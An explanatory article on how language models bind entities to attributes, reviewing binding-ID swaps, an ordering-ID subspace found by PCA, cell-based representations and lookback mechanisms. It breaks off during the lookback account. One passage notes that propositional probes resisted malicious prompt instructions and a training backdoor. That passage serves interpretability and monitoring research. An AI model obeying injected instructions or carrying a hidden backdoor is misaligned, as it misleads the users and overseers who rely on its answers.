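# How language models use an ordering-ID subspace to bind entities to attributes

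## What is binding in a language model, and what did binding IDs explain?

Binding in a language model means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. Suppose a text says that the coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M and the map is in Box H, and then continues "Box Z contains the". To answer "coffee", a model has to distinguish the boxes (the entities) and match each with its object (the attribute). In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small set of directions in the internal state of several models that encodes the order in which entities are mentioned. When they pushed the state for Box Z along the main direction, the model answered "stone", and a larger push produced "map".

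The ordering-ID work starts from an earlier explanation by Feng and Steinhardt (2023). In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, they proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract tag, a binding ID, and later finds the attribute by looking for the matching tag. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), a paper on attention in language models, credits them as the first to suggest this. Psychologists have long asked a similar question about how people who see a green square and a blue circle know that the green goes with the square.

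Binding is difficult for a language model because the pairings are new in each text. Training can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France in a model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Training can't supply the location of the coffee in a text the model has never processed, so the model has to represent the link between the coffee and Box Z in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each text.

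### Activations, directions and interventions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one activation per token, a vector of several thousand numbers. Each layer adds to the activations from the layer below. Much of what it adds comes through attention, which, in the models discussed here, moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the final layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next.

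An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed vector, and moving an activation along it means adding some multiple of that vector. A subspace is the set of points reachable by moving along a few such directions. Interpretability researchers often assume that models store features as directions. For example, one direction might carry the sentiment of a sentence, and moving an activation along it would change the sentiment and little else.

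Finding a direction that correlates with a property is easier than showing that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. For example, a probe might recover the order of the boxes because the model computed it for some grammatical purpose, even if the model doesn't use that order to name the contents.

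An intervention tests for this. The researcher changes the activation while the model runs, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the answer changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Evidence that A goes with B does not settle the harder question of whether changing A changes B. According to the paper, a successful edit supports the claim that editing this spot changes the behaviour on the prompts tried, but does not establish that the spot is *the* mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

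### The hypothesis and its two predictions

Feng and Steinhardt's main task, Capitals, pairs people with countries. In one example context, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city Bob lives in. To answer Bangkok, it has to find Bob's country in the context and then supply the capital from memory.

Under the binding ID hypothesis, the model assigns ID 0 to the first pair and ID 1 to the second, regardless of which people and countries they contain. The activations at "Alice" and "France" each encode the word's content along with ID 0. When the query mentions Alice, the model retrieves the attribute that shares her ID. The hypothesis also requires that nothing in those activations except content and ID affects the answer.

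If that is right, the activation at "France" should be interchangeable with that of any other country that came first in some other text. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. To test it, they ran Meta's LLaMA-30B on two contexts with different names and countries. They replaced the first country's activations in one run, at every layer at once, with those of the first country in the other run, and held the rest of the context fixed. As predicted, the model now favoured the new country's capital when queried about the first name, and its answer for the second name did not change. They then transplanted the first name along with the first country, including the token right after the name, which they had found also carries binding information. A query about the new name returned the new country's capital, and a query about the name they had overwritten gave roughly even probabilities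 across the candidates.

This result is evidence against the model binding France to Alice by writing "Alice" into the activation at "France". If it did, the transplanted country's activation would have contained a different name, and the query about Alice should have failed.

The other prediction, which Feng and Steinhardt call position independence, is that a model that matches IDs should give the same answers wherever in the text the activations appear. LLaMA and Pythia, the two model families they studied, use rotary position embeddings, which apply a token's position only when attention compares two tokens, rather than adding it to the activation at the start. This let Feng and Steinhardt change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation itself. They shifted the positions of the two names one token at a time until the names had swapped places. If position encoded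 the binding, the answers should have swapped too.

Almost nothing changed for the names. Countries gradually gained a little probability as they moved later in the text, no matter whom the query named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, plausibly caused by rotary embeddings weakening attention to distant tokens. To correct for it in their accuracy figures, they subtract the median log probability for attributes in a given position from the log probability of each attribute there. This seems fair, since a drift that favours the later country under both queries carries no information about which country goes with whom.

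### Adding and subtracting an ID

Up to this point the ID is only a name for whatever lets the matching work. Feng and Steinhardt's next step makes it something one can calculate with. They suppose that the model simply adds it to the content:

$$\text{entity activation} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{attribute activation} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ is a content vector for the entity $e$, and $b_E(k)$ is the binding vector for pair number $k$; $f_A$ and $b_A$ give the corresponding vectors for attributes. A binding ID is thus a pair of vectors, one for the entity and one for the attribute, which need not be similar.

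Nobody can read $b_A(k)$ off an activation directly, because it always comes mixed with content. Differences are easier to get. Take the activation of the second attribute in one context, subtract that of the first attribute in another, and repeat with many random countries. Any country is as likely to come first as second, so the content terms cancel on average and leave

$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0).$$

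Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples for this estimate and did the same for entities.

The swap adds $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activation at "France" and subtracts it from the activation at "Thailand". If the additive form holds, France now has ID 1 and Thailand ID 0, and the model should answer a query about Alice with Bangkok. The table gives Feng and Steinhardt's accuracies on LLaMA-30B, scored against the original pairing.

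| Binding vectors switched | Query about first entity | Query about second entity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attributes only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Entities only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Attributes and entities | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Attributes only, random vectors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Entities only, random vectors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Attributes and entities, random vectors | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With two candidates, a model that had lost track of who lives where would score about 0.5, so a score near zero means that it reliably gives the other person's city. The double swap is the strongest evidence that the edits don't work by damaging the activations. If they did, two edits should do more damage than one, but accuracy recovers, as it should when Alice and France both have ID 1. The random vectors had the same length as the real ones but pointed in arbitrary directions, so the size of the edit doesn't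 explain the effect.

The effect also appears when the task requires some extra reasoning. In a harder version, the context places Elizabeth in the capital of France, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model must name Elizabeth's favourite colour. On LLaMA-65B, switching one side lowered accuracy from 0.73 and 0.79 to between 0.24 and 0.28, and switching both raised it back to 0.71 and 0.77. In another variant, each sentence linked a name, a country and a hobby. Single switches left accuracy at 0.03 or below, and double switches restored it to at least 0.99.

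### How general the IDs are

If binding IDs are vectors, vectors that the model didn't produce itself might also work as IDs. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-13B, a smaller model chosen to save computing. They first erased the difference between the two pairs, which brought accuracy down to chance, and then gave each pair a new vector. They made the new vectors by mixing the difference vectors for the second and third pairs of three-pair contexts in varying proportions. Many mixtures worked, including some with negative proportions, but accuracy was close to 50% when the two pairs received nearly the same vector. The IDs therefore seem to be points in a continuous subspace rather than a set of separate labels, and the model can tell them apart only when they are far enough from each other.

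The vectors also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took three-pair Capitals contexts, erased the IDs, and inserted difference vectors measured either on Capitals or on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with vectors from Capitals, 0.80 with vectors from a task about people and the foods they like, and 0.71 with vectors from a task about coloured shapes. Vectors from a task that lists all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, the highest accuracy from another task. In Capitals, each name shares a sentence with its country, so an ID could have simply marked the sentence. The task that lists the names first removes this overlap between pairs and sentences.

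Vectors from a set of short biographies did much worse, scoring 0.47, but still beat zero vectors (0.30) and random vectors (0.31). Chance is 0.33. The biographies are a weak test because each attribute takes up a whole sentence, and Feng and Steinhardt did not expect editing a single token to work on them. In the Pythia and LLaMA families, the switches worked better in larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt report the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they examined.

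Multiple-choice questions were an exception. The options came first, each a letter followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a film review to classify. LLaMA-30B could not do the task in this order, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13B, a LLaMA model with further training on instructions. One context offered C for Negative and then A for Positive; the other offered A for Negative and then C for Positive. Copying the activations for just the end of the option word and the space after it from one context into the other was enough to change the answer almost completely. If those activations held only the word and an ID, copying them would have changed nothing, because the option words come in the same order in both contexts. The activations must therefore carry the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. The transplant test had given evidence against direct binding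 in Capitals, so a model's way of binding can evidently depend on the task.

Feng and Steinhardt presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024 and tested models from 2023. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine newer models on longer lists and pointed out that the original tests used no more than two or three entity-attribute pairs.

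Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, loosely replicated the ID swap result in small networks trained from scratch. Each training sequence had five tokens, consisting of two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then one of the entities repeated as the query. Their version of the swap flipped the answer 100% of the time, both in a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) and in a simpler network without attention. The rate dropped to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, and to 44% when each token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data, more than architecture, produces the mechanism. But every sequence in their task has the same five slots, so the swap can't show whether the networks use abstract IDs or slot numbers.

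The 2023 results have a milder form of that ambiguity. Feng and Steinhardt number the pairs by their place in the list, and they measured each binding vector as an average difference between one place and another. This average shows that something separates the second pair from the first, but not what it is. The position test narrows this down only a little, because it moved activations that the model had already computed from the text in its original order, and any trace of that order moved with them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, later acknowledged that the earlier techniques could not locate the subspace in which the binding vectors lie, or say how an entity's binding vector relates to its attribute's. The swap experiments would have come out the same way whether the ID was an arbitrary label or something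 closer to a count.

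## How was the ordering-ID subspace found, and what happens when it is edited?

If the tag is something like a count, there should be a direction in activation space along which the count goes up. Dai and colleagues looked for this direction. They numbered entities in order of mention, starting from 0, and called this number the ordering ID. In the opening example, Box Z has ordering ID 0, Box M has 1 and Box H has 2. Attributes have ordering IDs too, and an object keeps its ordering ID even if the text never puts it in a box.

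Dai and colleagues used 1,000 contexts from an existing entity-tracking dataset. Each context places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, followed by a query such as "Box Z contains the". They took the activation at the box letter in the query from each run, one layer at a time.

The letter in the query doesn't determine a box's position on its own, since Z might label the first box in one context and the sixth in another. If the activation at that letter reflects the order of the boxes, the model must have taken that information from the context.

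### Finding the direction

Stacking the activations gives a matrix $M$ with one row per query and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of an activation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the rows differ most. In symbols, it factorises the matrix, normally after subtracting the average row, as

$$M = U \Sigma V^{T}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components, sorted by how much the activations vary along each. Dai and colleagues plotted each activation along the first two components and coloured the points by ordering ID.

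In the middle layers, PCA showed boxes with the same ordering ID clustering together whatever their letter, and the ordering ID increased along one direction. PCA has no access to the ordering IDs, so the biggest differences it found could easily have been between letters instead. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the pattern is clear at layer 8, while the points in early and late layers are mixed together. This fits a hypothesis Dai and colleagues cite, that early layers piece tokens together, middle layers build features and late layers prepare the next token.

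They also tried two other methods. Partial least squares, unlike PCA, uses the ordering IDs, and looks for the directions that vary most closely with them. On a separate development set, its first direction and the first principal component both predicted the ordering ID almost perfectly. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, gave a similar plot, and editing along its directions had similar effects. So the result doesn't depend on using PCA. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, from a different group, adds some support. It applied PCA to the vectors that attention compares when it matches tokens, and also found order in the first few components.

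Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why PCA works here. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) suggests one based on seriation, a problem from archaeology. If objects of similar age tend to look alike, archaeologists can put them in order using a table of their similarities, though they can't tell from it which end is the oldest. Similarly, if boxes close together in the list have similar activations, then under some extra assumptions PCA will recover their order from those similarities, though possibly in reverse.

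A single direction is enough only when each entity has one attribute. In a short paper from March 2025, Dai and colleagues gave one entity three attributes, scattered through the list, and used partial least squares to predict the ordering IDs of all three from the entity's activation. Predicting them well took more than 20 components.

### Moving Box Z along the direction

To find out whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues edited the activation of the first entity in the query and let the model finish the sentence. Their formula is

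$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{T}(Bx + \beta v).$$

Here $x$ is the original activation at the chosen layer and $x^{*}$ is the edited one. $B$ is a $c \times d$ matrix whose rows are the first $c$ principal components, so $Bx$ gives the activation's coordinates in the subspace, and $B^{T}$ converts coordinates back into a full-length vector. Dai and colleagues define $B$ as $d \times c$, but the formula only works with the shape given here. The size of one step along the OI direction is $v$, the number of steps is $\beta$, from 0 to 6, and $\alpha$ scales the whole edit. For Llama2-7B, they used layer 8, $v = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 3.0$. They also set the second component to a fixed value, which has to be chosen.

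The main example adds a coat, a string, a watch and some meat to the list of coffee, stone and map. The unedited model completes "Box Z contains the" with "coffee".

| Steps added | Object with that ordering ID | Llama2-7B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The model repeats "map" at step 3 and never answers "coat". Dai and colleagues attribute this to each ordering ID occupying a range along the direction rather than a point. In an example with invented numbers, Box Z starts at 4 and each step adds 10, so it moves to 14, 24, 34, 44, 54 and 64. The model answers "stone" between 10 and 20, "map" between 20 and 35, "coat" between 35 and 43, "string" between 43 and 52, "watch" between 52 and 60, and "meat" beyond that. The second and third steps both land in the range for "map",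 and the fourth skips the range for "coat". A box that started at 6 would land on every object in turn. The ranges in this example have to differ in width, because equal ranges and equal steps could not produce a repeat followed immediately by a skip.

The paper prints 18 such examples, three for each of six relations. They contain 108 answers, and 88 of these match the number of steps. The other 20 are all objects next to the expected one, and 17 of them are one place too far along the list. All the answers after one or two steps match. After five steps, 10 of the 18 answers are wrong, and nearly all of these are the last object, so the chosen step size is probably slightly too large for the later part of the list. All the answers after six steps match too, but this is weaker evidence because there is no later object to overshoot to. Dai and colleagues don't explain how they picked the examples,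 so these counts may not reflect the success rate across all 1,000 contexts.

The formula itself has an odd feature. The principal components are at right angles to each other and have length one, so multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$Bx^{*} = (1 + \alpha)Bx + \alpha\beta v.$$

With the Llama2-7B settings, the new coordinate along the OI direction is four times the old one plus 7.5 for each step. Taken literally, this formula changes the activation even when $\beta$ is 0. It also quadruples any existing difference between two contexts, which may explain some of the misses. A later paper, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), uses a cleaner edit. It subtracts the activation's current coordinates from those of a target point and adds the difference, so with $\alpha = 1$ the activation moves exactly to the target.

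### How consistent is the effect?

Dai and colleagues use two measures across the full set of contexts. The logit difference is how much the edit changes one token's logit. For example, if the logit for "stone" goes from 12 to 15, the logit difference is 3. The logit flip is the share of contexts in which the edited model answers with a given attribute. Both are useful because a token's logit can rise a lot without the token becoming the top answer.

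As the number of steps grows, the original attribute's logit falls. The logit of each other attribute rises, peaks when the number of steps roughly equals that attribute's ordering ID, and then falls. At three steps, for example, the attribute with ordering ID 3 has its highest logit difference and is the most common answer.

Some of this agreement comes from tuning. Dai and colleagues chose the layer by trying the edit at every layer on a development set. The edit had the most effect at layers 7 to 15, roughly where the plots show a clear order, and its effect peaked at layer 8. They also chose the step size, and a suitable value will make the first step land on the second object. I find the other five steps the most convincing part of the result, because all six steps were the same size, and no single value could make the other five objects come up in sequence unless the model already represented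 them in order, at fairly even distances.

The published paper reports no edit along a random direction, although Feng and Steinhardt had included that control for their swaps. A random edit of the same size might well lower the logit for "coffee", but it is much harder to see how it could raise "stone", then "map", then "coat" in the order of the list. The missing control therefore leaves more doubt about the size of the effect than about its link to order. In 2026, Dai and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a related experiment on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They disturbed the activations of attributes in the context, either within a subspace that encodes the order of entities and relations or within a random one. Accuracy dropped significantly when they used the order subspace and changed little or not at all when they used the random one. This makes it less likely that a random edit would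 have produced the 2024 results, but the experiment tested whether the disturbance reduced accuracy, not whether it could steer the model's answer, and it involved different tokens.

### A second edit, using measured distances

The 2024 paper also includes an edit that does not need a hand-picked step size. Dai and colleagues took the coordinates of entities with ordering ID $k$, subtracted those of entities with ordering ID 0, and averaged over $n$ entities:

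$$s_{0 \to k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Bx_{k}^{i} - Bx_{0}^{i}\right), \qquad x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{T}s_{0 \to k}.$$

This is close to Feng and Steinhardt's way of estimating binding vectors, but it keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, and it edits the query instead of the context. Unlike the first formula, it leaves the activation unchanged when $k$ is 0, because the steering vector is then zero. It still involves some tuning, since $\alpha$ was 1.25 for Llama2-7B, which stretches the measured distance by a quarter.

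The results follow the same pattern as in the first edit. For example, adding $s_{0 \to 3}$ raises the logit of the attribute with ordering ID 3 and makes the model output that attribute more often. Because the distances now come from the model's activations, this is better evidence than the first edit that the model uses the direction at its natural scale.

Dai and colleagues don't say whether they edited the same contexts that they had used to find the direction. Other work suggests that reusing them would matter little. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui had already made similar edits to numeric properties such as birth years, fitting the directions on 1,000 entities per property and testing the edits on 100 others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also made its order edits with query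 entities that had not been used to find the subspace, and *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that order information transfers to new contexts.

A more serious limit is that both edits start from the first entity and move forward. If the direction works as a general scale, moving Box H two steps back should make the model answer "coffee", but the 2024 paper doesn't test this. Both edits also change only the query. They show that the model's answer depends on the ordering ID at the query's box letter, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the edits can't show how the model computes the order from the context.

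### Other relations and other models

Five more datasets replace the boxes with people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things. In one context, a bug is sold by Esta and a spawn by Fritz, and the query is "Person Esta is selling the". Dai and colleagues drew the objects from 224 words and the people from 523 names. Both edits worked in much the same way on all five relations in Llama2-7B. But the new datasets vary the vocabulary more than the structure, since every sentence still names the attribute before the entity and every list has one attribute per entity.

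The first edit also worked on Llama3-8B and on Float-7B, which Dai and colleagues describe as fine-tuned on code. They report similar results for two models from other families, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, but only on the box task. The settings varied a lot between models. The last column of the table gives $\alpha$ times $v$, the distance that each step adds along the OI direction.

| Model | Layer | $v$ | $\alpha$ | Distance per step |
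|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 10 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Float-7B | 10 | 2.55 | 5.0 | 12.75 |

These differences undermine one of the paper's comparisons. On the box task, the logit difference for the fifth attribute peaks at about 10 in Float-7B, against about 5 in Llama2-7B. Dai and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model is more sensitive to the edit, and suggest that this may partly explain why it is better at tracking entities. They describe the step value as the same in both models, and $v$ is almost equal. But $\alpha$ is larger for Float-7B, so each step moves its activation 1.7 times as far, which could account for the larger response. The edit is also at a different layer. The gap doesn't appear in every relation, either. For "bring", the plot axes indicate a lower peak for the fifth attribute in Float-7B than in Llama2-7B.

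## Is an ordering ID the same thing as a binding ID?

They differ by definition, because an entity and an attribute share a binding ID only if the text links them, while ordering IDs don't depend on that link. In practice the two are hard to separate. The coffee and Box Z both have ordering ID 0, and Feng and Steinhardt would also give the pair binding ID 0. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the two IDs are interchangeable when each entity has one attribute. Token position is a third candidate, since it increases with both IDs in an ordinary list.

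### Ruling out token position

The box letter in the query comes at about the same place in every prompt, so if the OI direction encoded token position, the model would have to be copying the position of the box's earlier mention. Dai and colleagues tested this in 2024 with three kinds of altered text.

The first kind repeats a dummy fact, such as "the PC is in Box Z". Suppose one text gives this fact twice and then puts the stone in Box M. Another gives it once, puts the map in Box H, and then puts the stone in Box M. Box M has the same token position in both texts, but it is the second distinct box in the first text and the third in the other. Dai and colleagues ran PCA on activations for boxes matched in this way and again found a direction along which the ordering ID increased. Token position and the number of preceding sentences can't explain that direction, because neither varies. But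 the number of repeats goes down as the ordering ID goes up, so a direction that tracked repetition could look much the same.

The second kind avoids that problem by putting filler before the list, ranging from "OK" to "There is no particular reason". Longer filler moves every box to a later position without changing the order. The value along the OI direction had almost no rank correlation with the length of the filler, but a high one with the ordering ID. This rules out absolute position but not distance, because filler at the front doesn't change the gaps between boxes.

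For the third kind of test, Dai and colleagues inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair, long enough to extend past where the original list ended. They then repeated the edit from the main experiment with the same settings. If one step along the direction meant a fixed number of tokens, a step forward from Box Z would now land on an "ah", and the edit should not make the model answer "stone". The results were similar to those of the main experiment. This is the best of the three tests because it changes the model's answers and because every step from Box Z has to cross the gap.

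These texts can't show whether the model counts boxes or facts, because each new box comes with a new fact. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* later presented evidence that the model counts facts.

### Does the direction encode binding?

To separate order from binding, Dai and colleagues wrote lists that put seven objects in five, three or two boxes. In the three-box version, the first three objects are in the first box, the next two in the second and the last two in the third. Only the first object has the same ordering ID as its box. The third object and the third box both have ordering ID 2, but the object is in the first box, so a model that matched objects to boxes by ordering ID would get this wrong.

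Dai and colleagues measured how far apart each object and each box lay along the OI direction, taking the object's activation from a query such as "The coffee is in". Objects tended to be closer to their own box than to an arbitrary one. The researchers then tried to identify the bound pairs from distance alone, using a cut-off chosen on separate data. For every type of list, distance along the OI direction worked better than distance along any other component they tried.

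So the direction helps identify bound pairs even when the numbers differ. But the lists still go through the boxes in order, so early objects belong to early boxes and late objects to late ones. If the model spread the objects and the boxes over the same stretch of the direction, bound pairs would be close together without any code for binding. A list that jumped back and forth between boxes would be a harder test.

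Another set of texts removes the relation altogether. One of them mentions an apple, says there is a Box E somewhere else, and describes a bell and Box F as scattered around. The apple is still the first object and Box E the first box, but the apple isn't in the box. Dai and colleagues compared the objects' places along the OI direction with those of the corresponding boxes. The rank correlation was slightly lower than in the original texts, but still strong.

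They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains little, if any, information about the relation. This seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to use the direction to read facts out of a model. Matching entities to attributes by their positions along it would wrongly put the apple in Box E.

The paper's first preprint called this direction a "BI encoding direction", where BI stands for binding ID. The later version calls it an OI (ordering ID) direction, but some of its plots still have "BI" labels, with a note that they primarily denote the ordering ID.

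### Comparing the two accounts

The evidence for the two IDs also comes from different parts of the model's computation.

| | Feng and Steinhardt | Dai and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens edited | Entities and attributes in the context | Entity in the query |
| Layers | All at once | One middle layer |
| Pairs per text | Two or three | Seven |
| Source of the vectors | Average differences between pairs | PCA |
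| Edit | Switch the IDs of two entities or two attributes | Move the first entity along the OI direction |
| Effect | The two answers change places | The answer moves down the list |

If a model answers by comparing the query with the tags it stored for the context, changing either one should change the answer. Both edits succeeded, as we would expect if they acted on the same code. But they would also succeed if the model translated an order code in the query into a different kind of tag before searching the context.

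Later work makes the distinction between the two less clear. Li and Webb describe their edit as a binding-ID intervention, but they made it at the query, as Dai and colleagues did. Li and Webb subtracted the average activation for queries about the first pair, added the average for the second, and tested the edit on entities left out of the averages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a signal for place in the list at the entity tokens of the context, mainly in layers 12 to 19, so order information is already present before the query. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order, independent of content, as a common finding of research on binding.

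Feng and Steinhardt's finding of position independence is compatible with this, because the activations they moved would have kept any record of their original order. Their test rules out only a model that looks up attributes by their current position. A model could still compute the order as it processes the text, store it in the activations, and then look up attributes without using position.

Dai and colleagues go further in their conclusion, saying that the order subspace is "used as the prototype" of binding IDs. This could mean that the model builds each binding ID out of an ordering ID, but the 2024 experiments don't establish that. The researchers changed the order code, saw a different answer, and inferred that the binding ID had changed in between. They acknowledge among the paper's limitations that they did not directly observe how the order code and the binding ID interact.

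On a weaker and more plausible reading, a model needs a different tag for each pair, and order of mention is a convenient way to supply them. Feng and Steinhardt's mixed vectors also worked as tags, though they need not correspond to any place in a list, which would be surprising if binding IDs were strictly place numbers. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* defines order of mention and binding identity separately. Each fact has both, and the model answers a question from the identity it finds at the right place in the order.

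### Finding the subspace by what it does

Feng and colleagues took a different approach in their 2024 work on propositional probes, which read statements such as "Alice lives in Laos" out of a model's activations. To do this, they needed to know which entity tag goes with which attribute tag. Average differences can't provide that, so Feng and colleagues assumed that some matrix $H$ measures the match, such that

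$$b_E(k)^{T} H\, b_A(k')$$

is large only when $k = k'$, that is, when the entity and the attribute belong together.

To find $H$, they started from a text with two pairs and erased the binding by moving the two entity tags to their midpoint, and the two attribute tags to theirs. The model then had to guess between the two countries. Next, they added a small vector $x$ to the first entity and subtracted it from the second, and did the same with a vector $y$ for the attributes. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of the correct answer, which is 0.5 when both vectors are zero. It rises if $x$ and $y$ match. The matrix is then, up to scale, the second derivative

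$$H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y),$$

which measures how much the effect of $x$ depends on $y$. A matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian, and the method takes its name from this.

The full system uses Tulu-2-13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Simple classifiers at layer 20 of 40 detect names, countries, occupations and foods. For each country, occupation or food, the system then picks the name that best matches it under a similarity measure built from $H$. Feng and colleagues trained the system on fixed templates and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations. Its score for recovering the right set of statements was within 10% of the score from asking the model directly. The extracted statements also stayed closer to the text than the model's own answers in three situations designed to distort those answers: malicious instructions in the prompt, a backdoor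 planted in training, and gender stereotypes.

This method finds directions that restore binding, whatever else they encode, so it doesn't need to assume anything about order. But each text describes only two people, so the results would look the same whether the tags were a count or two arbitrary labels.

### Several relations per entity

Real texts usually give more than one fact about each entity. In April 2026, Dai and colleagues extended their work to short stories with three entities, four relations and twelve attributes. In one story, Brad was born in Paris, lives in Houston, loves London and dislikes Detroit, and two other men have four cities each. Counting from 1, "Houston" has entity index 1, because Brad comes first, and relation index 2, because living somewhere is the second relation.

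Dai and colleagues used partial least squares to predict the entity and relation indices from the activations at the attributes in the context, mostly at layer 15. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a few components were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted along the first two components, with entity order on one axis and relation order on the other. They call this a Cell-based Binding Representation, in which each cell stands for one entity and one relation.

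The entity index is closer to a binding ID than the 2024 ordering ID was, because attributes bound to the same entity share an index. Brad's four cities all have Brad's index here, whereas under the earlier definition they would have ordering IDs 0 to 3. The order of the entities determines the value of the index.

In the standard stories, each person's four cities appear together, so the entity index could still be worked out by counting attributes. Dai and colleagues also wrote stories that alternate between entities. One lists the countries where a window, a glass and a keyboard were made, and then gives Germany as the source of the window's design. Germany is the fourth country mentioned but has the window's index, 1. The fit remained good on these stories, and a projection learned from one arrangement largely worked on others. This is the best evidence in the paper that attributes carry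 their entity's index and not just their own.

To check that the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. They moved the activations of attributes in the context to many points across the grid. An attribute's logit was highest in its own cell and fell as the activation moved away, although some cells were not visible in two dimensions. Changing the relation index of the example in the query also raised the logit of the same entity's attribute for the next relation. In both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, disturbing the grid lowered accuracy significantly, while disturbing a random subspace did not.

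The relation axis is harder to interpret. In the printed examples for each domain, the stories introduce the relations in the same order, with birthplace first and current city second. Relation index 1 could therefore mean "first relation" or simply "birthplace". Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third entities, and found that projections still transferred between the original and shuffled stories with an $R^2$ of around 0.8, where 1 would be perfect prediction. So the index doesn't just follow the order of facts within each description, but it could still reflect what each relation means, which shuffling doesn't change. In another of their tests, attributes with similar relations, such as two jobs that someone currently has, had similar representations in the subspace, which suggests that meaning does play a part.

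Transfer between domains is also imperfect. When Dai and colleagues fitted a projection on one domain, such as cities, and applied it to another, such as jobs, $R^2$ was typically between 0.45 and 0.8. In the longer paper, they improved these scores by first adding a translation vector, the average difference between the two domains' activations. But they computed a separate vector for each cell, so they had to know which cell an attribute belonged to before correcting it, and the vector may have supplied part of the answer. They find that this explains only part of the effect, because for some pairs of domains the vector alone does worse than the uncorrected activations. Even so, the improved scores are weak evidence for a structure shared across domains.

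Dai and colleagues also compared their method with the Hessian-based one on Tulu-2-13B. In their example, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. The task is to identify from the model's activations who is female. The table gives accuracy on texts that match gender stereotypes and texts that go against them.

| Method | Matches stereotype | Goes against stereotype |
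|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Hessian-based | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Cell-based | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Dai and colleagues tested their method on 400 texts and estimated the other figures from bar charts in the earlier paper, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.95 means little. The gap on texts that go against stereotypes is large enough to take more seriously. But in the example, the genders come in the same order as the people, so the second gender belongs to the second person. If the other texts have the same layout, a code for order alone would be enough to identify the right person.

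## How does the model use order to find the answer, and when is order not enough?

The 2024 edits to the ordering ID at the query changed the answer, but they didn't show the steps in between. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for those steps, called a lookback. The model makes two copies of an ordering ID. One copy, the address, sits next to information that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that information. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings the stored information, the payload, to the pointer's token.

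### Following a pointer

Each of their stories has two characters, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes is in the cup. On the lookback account, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. As it processes the story, the model gives Carla, the cup and the coffee an ordering ID of 1, because each comes second among the characters, containers or drinks.
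2. It copies Carla's ID and the cup's ID into the activation at "coffee". These copies are the address, and the payload beside them is the coffee's own ordering ID.
3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up their IDs again from the story, and the model copies these to the last token as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and brings back the drink's ordering ID.
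4. That ID now works as a pointer itself. A second lookback matches it to "coffee" and retrieves the word.

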